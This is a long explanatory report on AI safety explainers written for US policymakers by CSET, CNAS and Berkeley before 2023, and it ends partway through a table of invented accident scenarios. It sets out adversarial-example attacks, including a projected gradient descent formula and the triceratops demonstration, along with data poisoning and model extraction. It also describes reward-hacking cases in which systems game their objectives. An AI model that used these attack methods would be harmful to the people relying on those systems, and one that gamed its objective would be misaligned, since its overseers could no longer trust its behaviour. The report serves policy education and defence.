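# AI safety explainers for policymakers before 2023, and whether they prepared officials for frontier-model risk

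## What were these explainers, and for whom were they written?

AI safety explainers are short reports that explain to government officials and their staff how artificial intelligence systems go wrong, usually ending with a list of recommendations. Three American research centres matter most for the years 2020 to 2022: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence-policy think tank in Washington; and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The period ends in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Within months, governments were arguing about a kind of AI system that few of the explainers had discussed, and how much the explainers helped them is an open question.

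### Models, language models and frontier models

Most modern AI uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers, gives the example of telling apples from tomatoes. Both are round, red and shiny, so a programmer would struggle to write rules that separate them, but a program can learn the difference from enough labelled photographs of each, which is called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the program has no labels. It tries actions and adjusts to the results, as DeepMind's systems did when they learned to play Atari games using the on-screen score.

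This process produces a model, which Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, describes as a set of adjustable parameters, anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. In a neural network, the most common kind of complex model, the parameters set the strength of the connections between simple units arranged in layers. Training changes the parameters until the model's outputs fit the data. Developers may then freeze the model or keep updating it while people use it. Lohn also warns that training cannot distinguish the patterns designers want from those they would rather not have, such as human prejudice, so the model learns both.

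A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) listed next-word prediction among its examples of the instructions a designer might set, alongside scoring points in a game and finding photographs of cats. Next-word prediction turned out to be unusual, because a large enough model with enough text to learn from could also translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code, with no separate training for each. "Frontier model", a term that took hold in policy debate in 2023, means a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and large language models were the leading example.

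### Two forerunners

The CNAS primer, published in June 2018 with a preface by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, focused on national security. It already covered much of what later explainers taught about safety. It warns that a system can fail abruptly when the setting changes, that even its makers may be unable to predict or explain its behaviour, and that it may satisfy the letter of its goal while defeating the purpose. It also covers accidents that arise from interactions between systems, such as when two automated pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million.

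CNAS described current AI in its primer as "narrow", meaning competent in a single domain. That description is now outdated, but CNAS had good evidence for it at the time. DeepMind's AlphaZero could master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but only with a separately trained version for each, because learning a new task tended to erase the old one. The primer did report signs of change, including a February 2018 system that handled 30 tasks in a simulated environment. Still, an official who learned about AI from the primer would have pictured special-purpose machines and a revolution that would take decades to unfold.

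The other forerunner is *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an essay on the legal and security site Lawfare. Analysts already commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers harm that people intend or that follows from their unethical use of a system, such as fake video used for political disruption. Accidents cover harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. They added a third category, structure, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who use it, and how those surroundings shape the technology in turn.

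They illustrate this with the First World War. On one reading of its origins, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped cause the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

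Structural pressures can also be behind what looks like a simple accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars. Better engineering alone would not have removed the pressure they were under to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

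Each category of risk points an official towards different remedies. For misuse, a government tries to change the motives of a malicious person or cut off access. For accidents, it tries to make engineers more careful or more competent. Structural risk persists even when any one person behaves better, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended shared norms and institutions, and wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion. Two years later, Arnold and Toner focused mostly on accidents in CSET's main brief on the subject. They acknowledged that misuse was a real danger but set it aside, though they counted competitive pressure among the conditions that make accidents more likely.

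### The Georgetown centre

CSET began in January 2019, and Georgetown announced it on February 28. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* promised nonpartisan analysis and advice for policymakers and academics in the United States and abroad. The centre's mission statement, printed at the front of Lohn's primer, added the aim of preparing "a generation of policymakers, analysts, and diplomats".

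The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely finance. It recommended $55 million over five years to start the centre. In August 2021 CSET announced a further $42 million from the foundation, for a total of more than $100 million between 2019 and 2025. The foundation's own records list the later money as two grants, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August. With the first grant, these add up to $101.92 million, which agrees with CSET's total but not with its $42 million figure. CSET says that the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a much smaller backer, committed $5 million over five years to a project on AI and cybersecurity whose products included primers for policymakers.

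Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) why it wanted such a centre. It believed that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and it took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report that the former navy secretary Richard Danzig had written for CNAS. Some of the most important dangers of advanced AI, in its view, were accidents and "emergent effects", such as arms races, that no single component of a system produces. Better-informed officials might reduce both. The foundation also set out its doubts. The risks were speculative and poorly understood, so useful advice might not yet be possible, and drawing attention to the subject might bring on regulation too early and do harm. (Critics later objected to the foundation's influence in Washington,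 a dispute that belongs to the events of 2023.)

Concern about accidents was therefore part of the case for CSET from the start, but it never dominated the centre's work. By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, mentions military AI, robotics patents and small data among their topics. The safety explainers were a small part of this output. Helen Toner, who co-wrote several of them and later led the centre, told Schneider (2025), in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning they were not convinced that AI with general human-level ability was near. She also recalled a wide gap between the systems that researchers could test and the future ones that people feared. That gap helps to explain why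 CSET, which prized evidence, wrote about existing systems.

In the same interview, Toner said that besides publishing reports, CSET had from the beginning sought out the relevant policymakers, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation. The reports were also used for teaching. A set of CSET seminar slides on AI and cybersecurity, for example, explains the basics of machine learning with a diagram from Lohn's primer. Counting downloads or citations, or reading only the texts, would miss this briefing and teaching. The briefings also make CSET's influence harder to trace, since a private briefing may leave no public record.

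### The texts of 2020 to 2022

The main texts and events from the three centres, in order of date, are these:

- **January 2020, CNAS.** *The American AI Century: A Blueprint for Action*, published the month before, was the subject of a launch event for policymakers. It offered recommendations for keeping the United States ahead in AI, and CNAS (2019) told anyone who wanted a primer to look elsewhere.
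- **May 2020, Berkeley.** *Decision Points in AI Governance*, by Jessica Cussins Newman, examined how organisations put ethical principles into practice. One of its three cases, as reported in VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, was OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2.
- **May 2020, CSET.** An issue brief looked at machine learning from the standpoint of cybersecurity and, according to MeriTalk, gave policymakers a list of questions to consider.
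- **December 2020, CSET.** *Hacking AI* explained how attackers can deceive, corrupt or extract information from machine learning systems.
- **2021, CSET.** *Key Concepts in AI Safety* was a series of briefs. Its overview, which CSET had published by July, sorted safety problems into robustness, assurance and specification, and later parts took these up in turn. The part on specification appeared around December.
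- **July 2021, CSET.** *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* used invented but realistic scenarios to show what failures might look like, and proposed government action.
- **June 2022, Berkeley.** *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* offered draft guidance on catastrophic risks and on general-purpose AI.
- **Autumn 2022, CSET and CNAS.** Joint workshops drew lessons for AI from standards in fields such as finance and medical devices. CSET published the results only in November 2023.

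CNAS contributed strategy and partnered on workshops, and its clearest explainer remained its 2018 primer. It also worked on military AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records a grant of $101,187 for a group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways to prevent miscalculation between states.

Arnold and Toner wrote for US policymakers in general and assumed no technical knowledge. Lohn wrote for the national security community, especially people who must decide when a machine learning system is safe enough to deploy. The Berkeley centre also had a diplomatic audience. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* mentions the centre's work with cyber and technology diplomats from 25 countries.

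The Berkeley guidance, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), is only loosely an explainer. Barrett and colleagues wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency then drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and for the companies that would use the framework. They assumed that NIST lacked the staff time to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted passages that the agency could adopt unchanged. Each passage had to be clear, inexpensive to follow, compatible with firms' existing risk procedures, and possible for an auditor to check. Whatever failed these tests went on a list for later versions, and the list included guidance for general-purpose AI. They revised the document in February 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so its present wording may differ from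 what NIST could have read in 2022.

### What "preparing officials" could mean

The claim that these texts prepared officials could mean at least four things, and success in one would not imply success in another. Evaluators of a different programme on AI ethics and governance faced the same difficulty. Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022) lists research citations, training programmes, an informed public sector and changes in policy under separate headings in its contents, and a similar separation is useful here.

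In the weakest sense, officials were prepared if they knew that AI systems could cause serious harm by accident. The best evidence would be their own words in hearings, speeches or strategies from before ChatGPT, because the danger was widely reported afterwards. Citations are weaker evidence. CSET could say in 2021 that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had all cited its research, but citing a CSET study on another subject doesn't show that officials knew about AI safety. It also matters which danger officials had in mind, since someone alert to a faulty targeting system may never have considered a general-purpose model that thousands of firms build into their products.

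Preparing officials could also mean giving them terms precise enough to question a company's engineers or draft a requirement. Finding an explainer's words in official documents is weak evidence that the explainer supplied them, because officials could have learned them elsewhere. Engineers had used "robustness" for years, and the CNAS primer took its account of badly specified goals from a paper by AI researchers. Stronger evidence would be a citation, a drafter's recollection, or an unusual grouping of terms that an official text shares with one of the briefs and with few other sources.

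Influence on institutions and rules is easier to trace. If a government adopted a standard, funded a testing laboratory or set up a system for reporting AI failures, the public record may contain the submission that proposed it, the drafts and the final text. A reader can compare the Berkeley guidance with NIST's framework to see what survived. It is also necessary to check whether the agency would have done the same without the proposal, and whether the resulting rule covers frontier models at all. Many rules apply to a particular use, such as driving or medical diagnosis, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

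The last sense is trained people. Open Philanthropy listed preparing staff and students for policy posts among CSET's primary goals, and by August 2021 former CSET employees were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* describes a later programme for graduate students at Berkeley, which opened in 2022. Career records can show who went where and when, but not what knowledge they brought with them, and many of the people CSET hired for their knowledge of China or data science may never have read a safety brief. Evidence for this sense would have to establish three things about the same person: that they worked on AI safety at one of the centres, that they held a government post with some responsibility for frontier models, and that a decision or document from that post drew on their earlier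 work.

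## How did they explain the ways machine learning fails?

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series begins by pointing out that engineers can use established mathematics to show that an aircraft's control system is extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody can yet do this for a machine learning system. The series, by Helen Toner and Tim Rudner, then a doctoral student at Oxford, sorts technical safety problems into three kinds: robustness (whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), specification (whether its behaviour matches what its designers intended) and assurance (whether its operators can analyse and understand it). Arnold and Toner used the same division for their accident scenarios of July 2021.

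### Where the three categories came from

CSET took the scheme from the AI company DeepMind. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues set out the three categories in the first post on the DeepMind safety team's blog. They hoped the list would cover "a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation", a line that Vika (2018) shared on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, thanked Maini for feedback on their brief about specification. That brief also divides specification into the three levels that Analytics India Magazine had described in its account of the DeepMind post.

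Behind the post lay *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. As Sodhani (2018) recounts, the paper used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that can lead to accidents:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the shortest route goes through it.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
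- **Scalable oversight.** It cannot ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from occasional guidance.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping techniques, but never with a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- **Distributional change.** Habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

DeepMind's scheme put side effects and reward hacking under specification, and safe exploration and distributional change under robustness. Scalable oversight fits less neatly because it concerns both what people tell a system to do and how they check on it. Interpretability, which became CSET's main topic under assurance, wasn't one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

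The vocabulary CSET offered officials began as a research agenda, which may explain why it sorts failures by the kind of technical work that might prevent them. A regulator starting from scratch would more likely have sorted them by who gets hurt or who is liable.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Every useful model has to handle inputs that were absent from its training data. CSET's brief on robustness gives the example of a neural network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs. The network will probably cope with colour photographs, but it will fail on a picture of a fish because there were no fish in its training data. A difference between the data used in training and the data encountered in use is called distributional shift. People cannot always predict which differences will affect a model's performance.

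These failures start with what training optimises. For a model with parameters θ, an input x and its correct answer y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible, but the average can be small even when the loss on a rare case is large.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right 98% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night. If 95% of its test images show daylight, its score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or 96.1%. A city that uses it equally by day and by night will get 79%. The test score was accurate, but the same detector does worse in the city because half of its use there is at night, compared with 5% of the test images.

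The shift can be much harder to see than the change from day to night. STAI Summer School's teaching slides, *AI Safety and AI Alignment* (2023), which reproduce DeepMind's three categories, cite an experiment by Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley. The researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers still did worse on the new photographs than on the originals. An official who hears that a product is 96% accurate should therefore ask where the test data came from.

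### Inputs that an attacker designs

Distributional shift happens without anybody intending it. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model fail.

The attacker starts with an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph, and adds a change δ to it. The change has to stay within a set bound ε, usually small enough that people won't notice. The attacker's problem is then:

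maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

In training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a fixed set of photographs. The attacker instead adjusts a photograph to increase the loss, leaving the parameters unchanged. Both can use the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each parameter or pixel value.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, which repeats one step many times:

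x ← project( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker uses only its sign, moving every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction increases the loss. "Project" means moving any value outside the bound back to the edge of it. Suppose a pixel starts at a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

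Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture 224 pixels square, a common size for image classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A very simple model might multiply each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. If an attacker moves every number by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each move changes the total by only 0.0001, but together they raise it by about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.04. A neural network is more complicated, but small changes can add up in a similar way. In slides for a talk at NIST, the computer scientist Aleksander Madry labelled the added noise in one example "NOT random".

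Lohn used this method on a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted stone building at Georgetown. A common image classifier labelled the original "castle" with 85.8% confidence, which Lohn thought a good guess because the classifier had no label for universities. After a series of small changes, the picture looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence.

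The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, as Lohn did with "triceratops", replaces the correct label in this formula with the target label and makes the loss smaller instead of larger. If Lohn listed the model's top three labels, "triceratops" started with a probability of at most 2.4%, which gives a loss of at least 3.7. By the end, the loss was about 0.001.

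Lohn made many versions of the attack in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second on a free online processor. But Lohn had an exact copy of the model, which he compared to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. Without a copy, an attacker could send the same doctored picture to other classifiers and probably fool many of them, though getting them to answer "triceratops" would be harder. The advantage of having a copy matters to anyone deciding how closely to guard a model, but an official who remembers only the triceratops example might miss it.

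Developers can respond by training on attacked inputs. Madry's slides describe this as a contest in which the attacker makes each loss as large as the bound allows, and training looks for the parameters that minimise the average of those losses. This requires running an attack during training, and the resulting model may be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Hoffman devoted a CSET brief, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021), to this trade-off because a system that guards a network has to work under sustained attack without constant human supervision.

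### Poisoned data and system-level defences

An attacker who can alter the training data can also plant a pattern for the model to learn, which is called data poisoning. Lohn imagines a manufacturer whose software predicts next month's orders from past demand. An adversary alters the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, Syria receives half its usual tank oil the following month. Once the software has learned this pattern, the adversary can cause a shortage in Syria by ordering that many screws for Kazakhstan. The pattern makes no sense to a person, so an auditor is unlikely to look for it.

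An attacker can sometimes poison a machine learning system without breaking into it. For example, they could first distribute harmless software that resembles their malware. Once a machine learning antivirus program has learned that such software is safe, the malware may get through.

Lohn also covers attacks that steal information. An attacker who records enough of a model's inputs and outputs can build a close copy, which makes other attacks easier. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. Unusual confidence about John Doe's medical details may therefore reveal that his records were in the training set, even if the company has since deleted them.

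Lohn was pessimistic about defences within the model. A defence against attacks that keep the average change across a picture small may fail against attacks that instead limit the largest change to any one pixel. Developers can freeze a model to keep out new poisoned data, but then it can't adapt to new evasion attacks. He compared these weaknesses to flaws in computer hardware, which are hard to fix, and advised governments to assume that attackers would sometimes succeed. The system around the model should then prevent the model's errors from doing harm.

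Lohn's example is a sticker that makes a car's vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may still stop if its software accounts for the fact that intersections usually have stop signs, if its laser detects crossing traffic, or if it detects other cars stopping. Suppose the sticker works one time in ten and the laser misses crossing traffic one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, they will happen together only once in a thousand tries. But an attacker will try to cause both at once, and Lohn warned that attackers can compromise several components or find a single point of failure. Redundancy therefore helps most when the backups work in different ways.

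This advice was useful to officials with no technical training, because they could ask what happens when the camera is wrong, or whether the backup depends on the same data, without understanding gradients.

### How realistic is the attacker?

Some researchers had challenged the focus on tiny, invisible changes before Lohn wrote. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Real attackers seldom need to make undetectable changes to somebody else's picture. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock it down.

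Gilmer and colleagues proposed five kinds of attacker, according to what each may submit. The most restricted may make only changes that people can't detect. The second may make visible changes as long as the content survives, like a person who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to evade a copyright filter, knowing that viewers won't mind. The third only has to submit something that looks or sounds innocent, such as a television advertisement that gives hidden commands to a voice assistant. The fourth must keep a required payload, as with malware that still has to work. The fifth can submit anything. A defence against undetectable changes may do nothing against the other four kinds of attacker.

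The criticism applies to the triceratops example if a reader takes it as a picture of what an enemy would do. But a diagram in Lohn's primer lists the same five kinds of attacker and places the Healy Hall attack under the one with the strictest limits, and he warned against concentrating on adversarial examples and neglecting other attacks. The criticism also doesn't weaken his main recommendation, because a backup that catches a misread sign works whether the sticker is invisible or obvious.

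Adversarial examples also show how a model behaves under deliberate attack, which an average score doesn't measure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a reason to doubt that this weakness will disappear as systems improve, because adversaries have beaten even superhuman game-playing systems of the AlphaZero type. The opponent's moves are visible on the board, so these failures don't depend on changes too small to see.

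In July 2022, CSET again examined how realistic attacks on AI were, at a meeting it held with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center for industry security staff, academics, lawyers and government officials. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, appeared only after ChatGPT's release. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported that attacks on AI had mostly taken place in research settings, though there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep learning systems. Participants expected more attacks wherever fooling a model would bring money or a strategic advantage.

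They also explained why ordinary cybersecurity procedures fit AI badly. Security teams usually fix a software flaw with a patch, but removing a flaw from a model may require expensive retraining, possibly with worse performance on normal inputs, and sometimes it isn't feasible. If a company updates its model continually, a flaw may disappear before anyone has finished describing it. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since sunglasses make facial recognition harder but most people don't wear them for that reason.

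Given this uncertainty, the participants mostly avoided proposing sweeping rules. They saw no need yet to amend anti-hacking laws, and wanted governments to provide test facilities or enable security audits as well as write standards. Their message was more cautious than the opening of *Hacking AI*, which described machine learning as "rife with vulnerabilities". Both can be right, since criminals may rarely exploit flaws that are common in the laboratory while easier targets remain.

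### When the instruction is wrong

A robust system can still pursue the wrong goal. Rudner and Toner trace such specification problems to proxies. A designer has to give the system an objective that a computer can calculate, and this is usually a simplified version of the real aim. An image classifier is meant to label any picture correctly, but its proxy is to make few mistakes on a particular set of labelled pictures. A language model might be meant to respond sensibly to any prompt, but its proxy is to predict the next word, which they call "powerful, though far from perfect".

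Their example from everyday life is a social media company that uses machine learning to keep people watching. Suppose it wants to benefit its viewers but can measure only the minutes they watch. With invented numbers:

| Video | Minutes watched (the proxy) | Benefit to the viewer (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| News report | 6 | +3 |
| Music lesson | 8 | +4 |
| Conspiracy film | 12 | −5 |

If the catalogue contains only the first two videos, the proxy works, because the music lesson has both the most minutes and the greatest benefit. A test on this small catalogue would find nothing wrong. Once the company adds the conspiracy film, the same rule selects the worst video. A larger catalogue or a more thorough search makes this more likely, because there are more chances to find something that scores well on the proxy for the wrong reason.

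OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case from research, an experiment with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that points would be a fair measure of racing, and included the game in an internal benchmark. Its program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race.

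Rudner and Toner describe reward hacking, which they call specification gaming. Their examples include a noughts-and-crosses program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. In another, a dolphin in Mississippi got fish for bringing litter to its handler, so it hid its litter and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time. The dolphin example is easy to remember and shows that reward hacking doesn't require malice or human-like scheming.

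Rudner and Toner separate three levels of specification to locate the error. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer writes down, perhaps a reward for keeping away from other objects and a penalty for slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. If the first two differ, the designer gave the wrong instruction. If the robot's behaviour also departs from the written objective, better wording may not be enough.

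Real failures can fit more than one category. Amazon trained a tool on the CVs of people it had previously hired, then used it to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The tool gave lower ratings to CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner present this as a bad proxy, because the tool treated resemblance to past hires as a sign of a strong candidate. One could equally blame the data, which reflected Amazon's history of hiring more men. An official who wanted to prevent a repeat would probably have to examine both the proxy and the data.

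Rudner and Toner thought the crude cases mattered less to officials, since engineers usually catch a cheating robot before release. They worried more about slow, subtle errors that become visible only after a system has run for a long time or at large scale. They described three partial remedies:

- A system can imitate human demonstrations, though only for tasks that people can perform.
- It can learn from human feedback. In one experiment, people compared pairs of videos and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and after hundreds of these judgements a simulated robot learned to do one.
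- In inverse reward design, the system treats its written objective as evidence about what people want, instead of as the final word. This makes it more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

None of these guarantees success. In the meantime, Rudner and Toner suggested asking two questions about any proposed use of machine learning: what objective has someone specified, and what perverse behaviour might the system discover in pursuing it? These questions are probably the easiest part of the series for an official to use, because they apply to any system with an objective and require no mathematics.

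### Why testing isn't enough

Both kinds of failure matter more because developers can't find them all in advance, as there are too many possible inputs to check. Each of the 150,528 numbers in the small colour picture described above can usually take 256 values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of these pictures are meaningless static, but the Healy Hall attack shows that a harmful one can differ only very slightly from an ordinary photograph.

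Developers test a sample instead. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests in a row without a failure. This works only if the test cases come from the same mix as real use, which distributional shift prevents, and nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail.

Interpretability researchers try to supplement testing by explaining how a model reaches its decisions. Rudner and Toner start with a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. If the model starts at $20,000 and adds $500 for each year of age and $2,000 for each year of schooling, it predicts $72,000 for a 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling. Anyone can see that age contributed $20,000 and schooling $32,000.

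In their lay version, they write that a much higher number for age would mean the model treats age as more important, but they leave out that this is true only if the two quantities are on comparable scales. If the same model counted age in months, the number for age would fall to about $42 without changing any predictions.

In a deep neural network, no single parameter corresponds to a simple concept such as schooling. Rudner and Toner object to the popular term "black box" because researchers can inspect every parameter and know exactly what calculations the network performs. But researchers don't know how those numbers relate to concepts people care about, or why a network mistook a cat for a dog.

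One popular tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. For a German shepherd, it might highlight the large muzzle, which distinguishes dogs from cats. In one published example, the map showed that a network identified a sailboat partly by the surrounding ocean, so it might fail on a boat in a car park. An early method for making these maps measured how sensitive a label's score was to each pixel. Attackers use a similar calculation to decide which pixels to change.

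A saliency map doesn't show what would have changed the answer, or whether the system is accurate, fair or reliable. Rudner and Toner were unsure whether anyone would ever deploy truly interpretable deep learning systems, and suggested using simpler models where possible. That advice was practical for high-stakes decisions that depend on a few facts, but no simple model came close to the performance of deep networks on tasks such as recognising images or generating text.

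### People who stop checking

Assurance also depends on the people who monitor the machine, and they can come to trust it too much. Suppose an operator checks a hundred outputs and finds that 99 are correct. The next output will probably be correct too, and the operator may have other work to do. As the operator checks less often, more of the rare errors get through. A more accurate machine can make the problem worse, because the operator gets even less practice at finding mistakes.

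Confidence scores may add to this misplaced trust. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”*, a summary of a later brief in the series, explains that a well-calibrated model should be right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Good calibration can reduce overreliance by helping people see when to look more closely. But a model well calibrated on normal inputs may be badly wrong on strange ones. The model's confidence was higher after the attack, at 99.9% for "triceratops", so someone who relied on that score would have had less reason to check the answer.

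Explanations don't necessarily solve this either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose experiments Rudner and Toner cite on a different point, found that people who could see the workings of a simple model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This raises a problem for Lohn's recommendation of human oversight as a backup. A person who approves nearly everything adds little protection, so an agency that relies on human review should measure how often its reviewers catch deliberately planted errors.

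### What the scheme simplified

The three categories overlap more than the briefs suggest. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Reward hacking fits the same description. Clark and Amodei noted that a neural network that learns the reward may have its own adversarial examples, which are situations it scores highly for no sensible reason. A system that found one would have a specification problem caused by a robustness problem, and if an official had assigned the two to separate teams, neither team might be looking for it.

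CSET also narrowed the meaning of assurance. DeepMind's short definition, as the summer school slides reproduce it, was to "monitor and control system activity". CSET's definition covers analysing and understanding a system but doesn't mention control, and its brief on assurance is about interpretability. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) narrowed it further by mapping the research literature under robustness, interpretability and reward learning, with no separate heading for how to stop or correct a system that is already misbehaving. CSET's overview also set aside the training of operators, although assurance depends on them.

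*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) divided the field differently from CSET, into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It emphasized long-term risks and rare, extreme events, and argued that the "emergent capabilities" of modern systems, meaning abilities that nobody designed, called for new approaches even to old problems. The CSET scheme could describe systems that failed at their task or pursued the wrong one, but it gave officials no category for systems with abilities their makers hadn't expected.

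## What accidents did they describe, and what did they ask governments to do?

In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, Arnold and Toner gave officials twelve short stories about AI systems failing in hospitals, power companies, factories and armies. They invented accidents because those on record were a poor guide to what might happen once the same technology ran power plants. Organisations had so far used AI mostly for low-stakes work such as ranking newsfeeds and choosing advertisements. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because organisations seldom remove software once they depend on it. Airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still used COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and Arnold and Toner thought the flawed models of 2020 could also be running decades later.

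The real accidents the explainers listed included self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, and a racially biased hospital algorithm. These were serious, but most of the hypothetical accidents were sudden disasters on a much larger scale.

### Twelve invented accidents

Six of the stories illustrate robustness, three illustrate specification, and three illustrate assurance. The last column gives the sources Arnold and Toner named in their endnotes.

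| Type | What happens | What inspired it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A skin cancer app, trained mainly on data from northern Europe, misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds die | A 2018 article on dermatology software and dark-skinned patients |
| Robustness | After a software update, driverless taxis brake for Bruce Springsteen's face on bus advertisements, causing thousands of collisions | A Chinese camera system that mistook a face on a bus for a jaywalker |
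| Robustness | A missile defence system mistakes glare for an attack | A 1983 nuclear false alarm and the USS Vincennes |
| Robustness | A utility's software reads simulated data as a real oversupply of power and shuts down plants | The 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii; Google's automated data centres |
| Robustness | Storm-damaged sensors mislead a chemical plant's controller, and chlorine gas escapes | None given |
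| Robustness | Insurgents paint misleading graphics on vehicles, and US air strikes kill 140 schoolchildren | Research on altered street signs and on a turtle that software labelled a rifle |
| Specification | The utility's new software chases profits in a heatwave until its turbines break | None given |
| Specification | Navigation apps send drivers down empty roads in an area evacuated because of wildfire | Reports from California in 2017 |
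| Specification | A chip factory's software destroys the factory's machines | A game-playing program; a cyberattack on a German steel mill |
| Assurance | A tanker's crew relies on a vision system, skips the usual watch and hits debris | Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) |
| Assurance | Software sends New York's ambulances to a few hospitals in Queens, and dispatchers assume it knows best | Paul Scharre's work on autonomous weapons; an article on navigation apps and traffic |
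| Assurance | An autopilot dampens the pilots' corrections, and the plane crashes into a hotel | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes |

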